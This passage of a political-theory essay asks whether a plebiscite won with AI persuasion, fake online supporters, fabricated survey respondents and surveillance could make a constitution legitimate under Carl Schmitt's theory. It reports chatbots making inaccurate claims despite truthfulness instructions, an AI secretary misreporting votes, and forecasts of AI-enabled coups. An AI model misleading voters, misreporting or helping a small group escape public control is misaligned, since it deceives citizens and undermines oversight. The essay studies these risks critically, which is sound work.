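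Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots hold short conversations with voters before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. American voters had been hearing about both candidates for months, which may explain the smaller effect there.

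The chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, worry that AI may exploit gaps in what the models "know" and so mislead voters more on one side than on the other. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could make people more resistant, but people in an experiment also pay closer attention than voters who come across a chatbot during a campaign.

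AI systems now persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

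The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It produced replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and pace of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. The AI also affected what people did with their own money. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

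Most of AI's persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly longer. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A government that used AI to talk to people in the week before a plebiscite could still have most of the effect on the day of the vote. To keep people persuaded, it would have to keep talking to them, and these experiments did not test the effect of years of conversation.

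### Faking a public

Governments invented supporters long before chatbots. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. They identified more than 43,000 social media posts that government employees wrote while posing as ordinary citizens. From these they estimated that the authorities fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. The posts praised the country and its revolutionary heroes and seldom argued with critics. They often came in bursts when protest seemed possible, apparently to change the subject.

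That took a lot of office work, most of which AI can do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate their aims, vary their wording and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could enter many separate communities and make an opinion look popular in all of them, creating a "synthetic consensus" that real people might then join.

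Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that this is a forecast. They also caution that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter operation during the 2016 American election, researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the operation's content. Making posts cheaper doesn't solve the problem of reaching people who would not otherwise agree.

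The campaigns that investigators have caught are less advanced than a swarm. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a campaign run by Russians and another that appeared to come from Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently had no idea who employed them. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. They also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

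The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republications, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, replies or views. These comments were the closest the operations came to a synthetic public, but they achieved the least. The operations did better where they relied on the credibility of real editors and researchers. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

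Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of severity, its first ratings in the high-impact range. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had already described a variation on the method, in which accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. That operation tried to change what a real speaker believed about his or her audience. OpenAI can only see what people do with its own models, so these cases provide little evidence about operators who run an open model on their own computers.

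AI can also fake a public by answering polls. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys as an invented person with a particular age, income and home state. It remembers its earlier answers and makes typing errors suited to its supposed education. It passed 99.8 per cent of the standard questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. After a single instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of invented people who preferred the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent, although they still reported the same party loyalties.

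Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls taken in the last week of the 2024 campaign. The numbers are this small partly because the race was close. Making 40 per cent support look like 60 in a poll of 1,500 real people would take 750 fake respondents, a third of the enlarged sample.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven commercial platforms. Their tests included checking typing patterns and hiding instructions that only a machine would read. Between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed at least one test, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text. One AI program, whose designer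 knew all the tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues think fraudsters would not use it. The cost would not stop a government, which could run 52 such AI respondents for about $324, though it would also have to get them onto the survey panel.

Much of this distortion has no political purpose. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people behind these agents are mostly trying to earn a few dollars, yet the answers still enter the data that officials use. Surveys that choose respondents by address or interview them in person are much harder to corrupt. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the problem of AI respondents as virtually nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. A ruler who controls the polling institutes doesn't need AI, because officials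 can invent the figures, as Lucien Bonaparte's did in 1800. Fake respondents are useful because they can corrupt a poll run by someone the public trusts.

### Producing sameness

Persuading people about a policy does not make them feel that they belong together. The closest evidence on whether AI makes people more alike concerns their writing. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

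In a 2025 experiment that bears more directly on the question of peoples, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 Indians and Americans to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions for how to continue. With the suggestions, the two groups' texts became more similar, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans.

Schmitt thought democracies need citizens who resemble one another and differ from foreigners, whereas a model used all over the world may make a country's citizens more like people everywhere else. A government could train a national model to stress one history and one way of speaking, but people who write in the same style need not feel any loyalty to each other.

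Shared tools can also move opinions in one direction. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for that answer, and many also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. Most had not noticed that the assistant was biased. If millions of people used the same assistant, it could push them all the same way without starting an argument. But the experiment covered only one question in one sitting, so it can't show how large the effect would be across a country.

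AI can also help people agree openly. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, in a study published in 2024 with more than 5,000 British participants. It works in several steps:

1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
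3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks the winner.
4. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight points. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms, so the system did more than write down what most people thought.

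This experiment is the best evidence that AI can bring people together, and its result depended on participants being free to object. The AI mediator had no stake in the result. The experiment did not test whether a group would notice a mediator that quietly favoured its owner's position, which seems the more relevant case for a ruler. It also did not show that people who had agreed on one question felt more like one people.

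Related experiments suggest that relations between people who disagree can improve without their views converging. In a study published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had an AI assistant suggest politer wording to Americans who were arguing online about gun control. The conversations improved and people became more willing to respect the other side, but their views on guns did not change. Sara Fish and colleagues used a language model to write a set of five statements that together represented 100 Americans' views, and 93 of the 100 felt mostly or perfectly represented. Because this method keeps disagreement visible, it would be of little use to a government that wanted to display unanimity.

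### Silencing refusal

In Nazi Germany, many voters said yes because they feared someone could find out how they had voted. AI can make such fears more reasonable. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to tell American Democrats from Republicans, with 85 per cent accuracy when they compared one of each. Kosinski later tried the same with photographs of more than a million people. A facial-recognition program picked out the liberal from a pair of faces, one liberal and one conservative, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

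These figures are less useful for finding dissidents than they sound. Suppose 50,000 people in a city of a million oppose the government, and a system correctly classifies 85 per cent of opponents and 85 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 42,500 opponents and 142,500 other people. A fair court could not use such a list. A government that only wanted people to be careful might not mind the errors, because they would give everyone reason to worry.

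The best evidence on protest comes from China. In a 2023 study, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Police bought more of these systems after protests in their area. Where they had bought more, weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to fewer protests. Using the weather makes it less likely that the result arose because quieter places happened to buy more technology, though police may have changed other tactics at the same time. The study measured protests, not opinions, so the people who stayed at home may have been as angry as before.

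Surveillance can also silence people whom nobody has threatened. Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles about terrorism after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance became public. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes interviews in which participants felt that software that guesses people's political preferences from their posts would make them less free to use social media. This is weak evidence about AI, because participants were reacting to a prototype and saying how they would feel. But people under surveillance also look for ways round it. Some of the participants' friends were already writing "G4Z4" for Gaza to get past the platforms' algorithms.

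### Outside the experiments

A persuader in real life has rivals, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2025 that smaller models can be persuasive too. When they used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An opposition party could do the same if it could get its system to voters.

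Competing AI companies may still offer less variety than their number suggests. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. According to the 2026 study of expert persuaders, even when both sides in a contest have equal access to the models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for.

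Distrust of AI could limit its influence, but in experiments so far, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. People's limited attention may be a greater obstacle. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Few citizens would spend that long discussing pension reform with a government chatbot. A campaign might therefore achieve more by reaching more people than by being more persuasive.

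Participants in the experiments could also read a newspaper and talk to friends, which may be one reason the effects faded. If one government controlled the chatbots, the news and the social networks, people might hear nothing that contradicted the chatbots, and the effects could last longer. But people might also stop believing any of it, as many East Germans stopped believing their newspapers. The experiments can't show which would happen, and researchers could not ethically put a population under such a monopoly to test it.

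Schmitt expected a people with a firm sense of friend and enemy to withstand whoever controlled the press and film. No study has tested whether AI can give people that sense or take it away. The persuasion experiments covered taxes, candidates and charities, but not whether a participant's neighbours belonged to the same nation or whether the nation should have a new constitution. Nor has anyone measured the combined effect, in a vote, of one organization persuading the voters, generating the apparent majority around them and being able to guess who had refused.

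## Would acclamation produced with AI found a legitimate order?

If one organization could persuade the voters, invent a majority around them and guess who had refused, it would probably win its vote. On Schmitt's theory, the result would seem to be a legitimate constitution. The argument has four premises:

1. A constitution is legitimate if an existing people wills it (p. 138).
2. A people's acclamation shows what it wills (p. 131).
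3. Nobody may require a procedure before accepting that the people has spoken (p. 130).
4. Whoever controls powerful AI can produce both a people's unity and its acclamation.

It follows that whoever controls powerful AI can make its own constitution legitimate.

The first three premises are Schmitt's. The fourth is an empirical claim, and the evidence so far supports only a small part of it. Experiments show that AI changes opinions on single questions, but nobody has shown that it can make a people. The argument is still worth testing, because a theory of legitimacy should not depend on the technology staying weak.

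An organization could produce acclamation by counterfeiting it or by causing it. If it invents supporters, the second premise fails because there is no will behind the applause. Schmitt could say so himself, since he warned that the people's will is easily falsified (p. 131). If it gets real people to want its constitution, their applause does show what they want, and all four premises may be true. This case is harder for the theory because exposing fake accounts would not help.

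### Which premise to give up

Kelsen would reject the first premise, since he did not think a people had a single will. Loughlin would reject the second, because he thinks no crowd or institution can settle who speaks for the people. Habermas and Arato reject the third and ask how people formed their opinion and who was free to object. Colón-Ríos also gives up part of the third, since he wants citizens to have a fixed way to reopen the constitution. Kalyvas changes the first premise to require that people helped make the constitution as equals, which voters who approve someone else's draft have not done. Lindahl lets the people's will come after the founding, provided they can refuse.

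Chen could accept the conclusion on behalf of a ruling party, but he hardly needs it. If the people is by definition under the party's leadership, applause adds nothing to the party's authority. Surkov's leader, who understands a deep people that polls cannot reach, does not need applause either. An organization whose AI systems process what millions of citizens say in private could make Surkov's claim with better evidence than he had. But Schmitt wrote that any attempt to establish a definitive, binding interpreter of the people's will contradicts his theory (p. 128).

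Schmitt himself cannot drop any of the first three premises without dropping the theory, so he would have to resist the fourth.

### A safeguard that the same power can make

Schmitt thought that citizens who were alike and knew their enemies could resist the people who shaped public opinion in his day (p. 275). His argument holds only if those who shape opinion cannot also make citizens alike.

Suppose an organization spends ten years using AI tutoring programs, assistants and news summaries to teach a country one account of its past and one list of its enemies, and the citizens come to accept both. By Schmitt's standard they are well protected against manipulation because they are alike and sure of their enemies, although the organization has manipulated them more thoroughly than any press baron could. A country whose citizens still quarrelled about their history would count as more vulnerable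 by that standard, but more of its citizens would notice what the organization was doing.

Schmitt cannot dismiss this likeness as artificial, because he accepted that revolution, war and assimilation can all produce it (p. 262). He would need to explain why its origin matters when AI produces it but not in those cases. His safeguard still offers some protection against outsiders, since a foreign government's chatbots may well fail to persuade people who regard that government as an enemy. But it offers no protection against an organization that people think of as their own.

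Schmitt could reply that somebody has always made public opinion, as the demagogues of Athens did, and that if influence alone invalidated a decision, no people would ever have made a valid one. But an Athenian who had listened to one speaker could listen to another before he voted. That a people can decide under influence doesn't mean it can decide when all the influence comes from one source.

A better reply is that a people ready to act as one is a people no matter who made it, so the circle of people and founder is harmless. Schmitt's own example is France, which its kings had made a single state (p. 127). But the French used that unity against the king, which is good evidence that the decision was their own. The kings had made a people but could not control what it would later want. An organization that talks to every citizen every day might be able to make a people and also control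 what it wants. If the organization could always talk the people out of wanting to use their constituent power, they would have that power in name only.

### When acceptance does not count

The British philosopher Bernard Williams offers a principle for such cases in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). People's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social thought to which Habermas belongs.

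Schmitt could not easily dismiss Williams as a moralist. Like Schmitt, Williams thought that politics begins with the problem of order and safety, and he rejected theories that treat politics as applied morality. He derived his principle from what it means to claim authority. The Spartans regarded the helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and for a time Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them on taking office. A helot who revolted was simply fighting back. Most governments, by contrast, coerce people and also tell them that they would be wrong to resist, so they owe each of those people a justification. Success in coercing them cannot be that justification, because "power itself does not justify". Schmitt had written that political power has value because it exists (p. 76). But an organization that holds a plebiscite has already conceded Williams's point, because it is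 asking for something that force cannot supply.

Schmitt and Williams also disagree about what silence means. Schmitt took the absence of protest in quiet times as continuing consent (p. 132). Williams observes that coercive power can drill people into accepting it, so a government may owe a justification even when nobody demands one.

Williams admitted that it is hard to say what counts as "produced by" power. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, thinks the principle is about knowledge, because it rules out a circle in which a ruler's power is the only support for the ruler's claim to authority. Aytac objects that this rules out too much. People may accept a state because its power over others has become part of their identity, even though the state has not coerced them. Aytac would limit the principle to domination, including subtle kinds such as indoctrination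 in schools that parents cannot refuse.

With that limit, the principle would not cover many uses of AI. Nobody forces citizens to consult a chatbot, and its owner may have no coercive power before the vote, so even Williams's own wording might not apply. But the objection to circular support does not depend on force. Suppose an organization could have won 92 per cent of the vote for a fair constitution and 90 per cent for one that served only its drafters. We could then learn from the result how persuasive the organization is, but almost nothing about what it proposed. A wider version of the principle is more useful for AI: acceptance does not support a claim to power if the claimant could have obtained that acceptance regardless of the claim's merits.

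### Schools and campaigns

Even the wider version does not condemn ordinary education. Williams suggested elsewhere that we ask whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A girl who learned arithmetic in a compulsory school will not give it up when she considers why she had to attend, because she can check the sums and her teacher had nothing to gain from teaching false ones. She might give up the belief that the government is just if she realized that she held it only because the government's employees taught it to her, and that the government benefits from it. But school also taught her to read, so she can test that belief too if she can get hold of what the government's critics have written.

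Campaigns are one-sided on purpose, but they leave voters free because other people campaign for the other side. It therefore makes more sense to judge an acclamation by whether people still have the means to find out what is wrong with a proposal than by whether they were informed or persuaded, or whether a human or a machine did it.

Outsiders could test the organization's assistant by showing it two draft constitutions, one that limits the president to five years and one that appoints him for life, each labelled as the organization's own proposal. An assistant that warmly recommends both would have recommended whatever the organization proposed. The organization could also publish its instructions to the assistant after the vote and let people vote again. Williams saw the weakness of such tests. People use their other beliefs to judge how they came by a belief, so those who owe nearly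 all their beliefs to the organization may see nothing wrong with how it persuaded them.

### A vote won with 92 per cent

In a hypothetical country, a few company directors and ministers control the AI systems that most people use for news, work and advice. They publish a constitution under which a permanent council, which they appoint, can veto any law. Their AI assistants recommend it to everyone, partly with false claims. Most of the online accounts that praise it belong to invented citizens. No rival AI system is available. People vote by phone, the group can trace every vote, and the constitution provides no way to repeal it. Turnout is 85 per cent, 92 per cent vote yes, and the count is honest.

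The table keeps the result at 92 per cent and changes one of these conditions at a time, then all five together in the last row. Chen's verdict in every row would depend on whether the group already led the people, and he would have to reject any right to dismiss the group.

| Change | 1928 theory | Democratic defenders | Procedural critics | Critical theory principle (wider version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
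| None | Legitimate, unless the voters were slavish | Not legitimate: people only approved a finished draft | Not legitimate | The yes does not count |
| No fake voices | Legitimate, with less reason for doubt | Not legitimate | Not legitimate: no opposition, no secrecy | Does not count |
| Only true claims, but one-sided | No difference | Not legitimate | Not legitimate: nobody put the other case | Does not count if people could not hear the other case |
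| Rival AI advisers for everyone | No difference if the people stays united | Better, but citizens had no part in the drafting | Better, but fear may explain the yes | May count for voters who were not afraid |
| Secret ballot | Legitimate, though the method is less democratic | Not legitimate | Better, but still no real debate | Does not count: fear is gone, but one side did all the persuading |
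| Right to reverse | No difference: the people always has it | Partly legitimate for Colón-Ríos, if citizens can start the process themselves | Provisional at best | Depends on whether the group could produce the next answer too |
| All five | Legitimate | Largely legitimate for Colón-Ríos, not for Kalyvas | Mostly legitimate, though Arato would want opponents at the drafting | Counts, but the group still owes the other 8 per cent a justification |

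Schmitt's verdict barely changes, because the five conditions concern how people reached their answer, and his theory sets no requirements for that. His only ground for rejecting the original vote is his remark about slavish voters (p. 280), and he didn't explain how to recognize them.

The secret ballot protected Chilean voters from landlords who could punish them for their votes. It protects voters less from AI assistants, which have already persuaded them by the time they enter the booth. Voters with rival advisers but no secret ballot are informed but afraid of punishment. A vote therefore needs both a secret ballot and rival advisers. Those advisers must also be independent of each other, and they may not be, because models from different companies often give similar answers.

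True but one-sided persuasion is the hardest condition to judge. Suppose the constitution really does abolish an unpopular tax, and the assistants discuss the tax but never mention the council. The voters believe nothing false. Party leaflets are just as selective in any election, and no court annuls the result, because the other parties print leaflets too. Williams thought free speech mattered in the first instance because citizens need to know whether their state meets the demand for justification. That is a reason to judge everything voters could hear, rather than each message by itself.

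### When nobody has to heed a no

A right to repeal a constitution is worth little if people cannot enforce it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has so far needed many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Pinochet had to accept defeat in the 1988 plebiscite partly because his fellow commanders would not help him stay. If AI systems could do the work and fighting of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need them. It would then lose a practical reason to care whether the public said no, and a constitution could contain a generous right of repeal that nobody was able to use. This is a forecast, and governments still depend on human soldiers and officials.

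Schmitt defined constituent power as a political will whose power or authority is "capable" of deciding how a political unity exists (p. 125). If a people's refusal has no effect, it is hard to see how the people could still have such a will. The group would have it instead, and Schmitt did allow an organized minority to hold constituent power (pp. 129–130). On his definitions, then, the plebiscite would have decided nothing. The new constitution would be the group's decision, and the group could not call it democratic.

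### Procedures that AI can imitate

The procedural critics handle the invented case better than Schmitt does, but AI is a problem for them too. The group could easily meet many formal requirements. It could hold a six-month consultation, receive a million comments written by its own systems, and publish a reasoned answer to each. A court that checked the steps one by one might find nothing missing. Even a round table of rival parties would be less plural than it looked if they all took advice from the group's assistants.

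An experiment from April 2026 shows that a debate can have the right form but little real opposition. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 assemblies in which AI characters debated and voted on a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. The characters included an idealist, a libertarian and, in half the assemblies, an authoritarian, but in each assembly a single model played all of them. The authoritarian voted for every provision with two of the six model families, and cast 94 per cent of its votes against with another. Either way, the finished constitutions covered much the same themes as those written without an authoritarian. The character that spoke first supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, and most of the others about 15 per cent each. The secretary, who was meant to be neutral, misreported some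 of the votes.

Ricaud and Galushko, referring to Sieyès and Schmitt, say that such assemblies exercise a "synthetic" constituent power. They mean an approximation, because the models have no sovereign political agency and no democratic mandate. Schmitt and his critics could all agree with that. The risk is that somebody will pass the approximation off as the real thing. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that future AI characters could recreate Habermas's ideal speech situation, a discussion free of coercion, to see whether it leads to shared norms. This is a reasonable research project, but it could be misused. Under Habermas's standard, a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it, so a group in power could run the simulation and tell its citizens that they would have agreed. Whoever convenes such an assembly also sets its task. In the experiment, the models were not asked for rules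 about humans, and only 13 of the 40 constitutions contained any.

The AI company Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that a private company is making political choices for everyone. He proposes that real citizens draft the principles through public hearings and citizens' assemblies, and that all leading models in a country, whether run by a company or the state, be trained on them. In the invented case, this would give people other than the owners some control over what the assistants tell voters. But it would have to happen early, because once citizens do most of their deliberating through the group's assistants, the group can influence the rules that are meant to restrain it.

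Schmitt's insistence on physical assembly has more force now that AI can write a million online comments, because a full hall is still evidence of real supporters. But a crowd can frighten dissenters, so citizens could discuss a draft face to face and then vote on paper in a booth, with observers from both sides at the count. AI could not add to their number or read their ballots, though it might have shaped their views beforehand.
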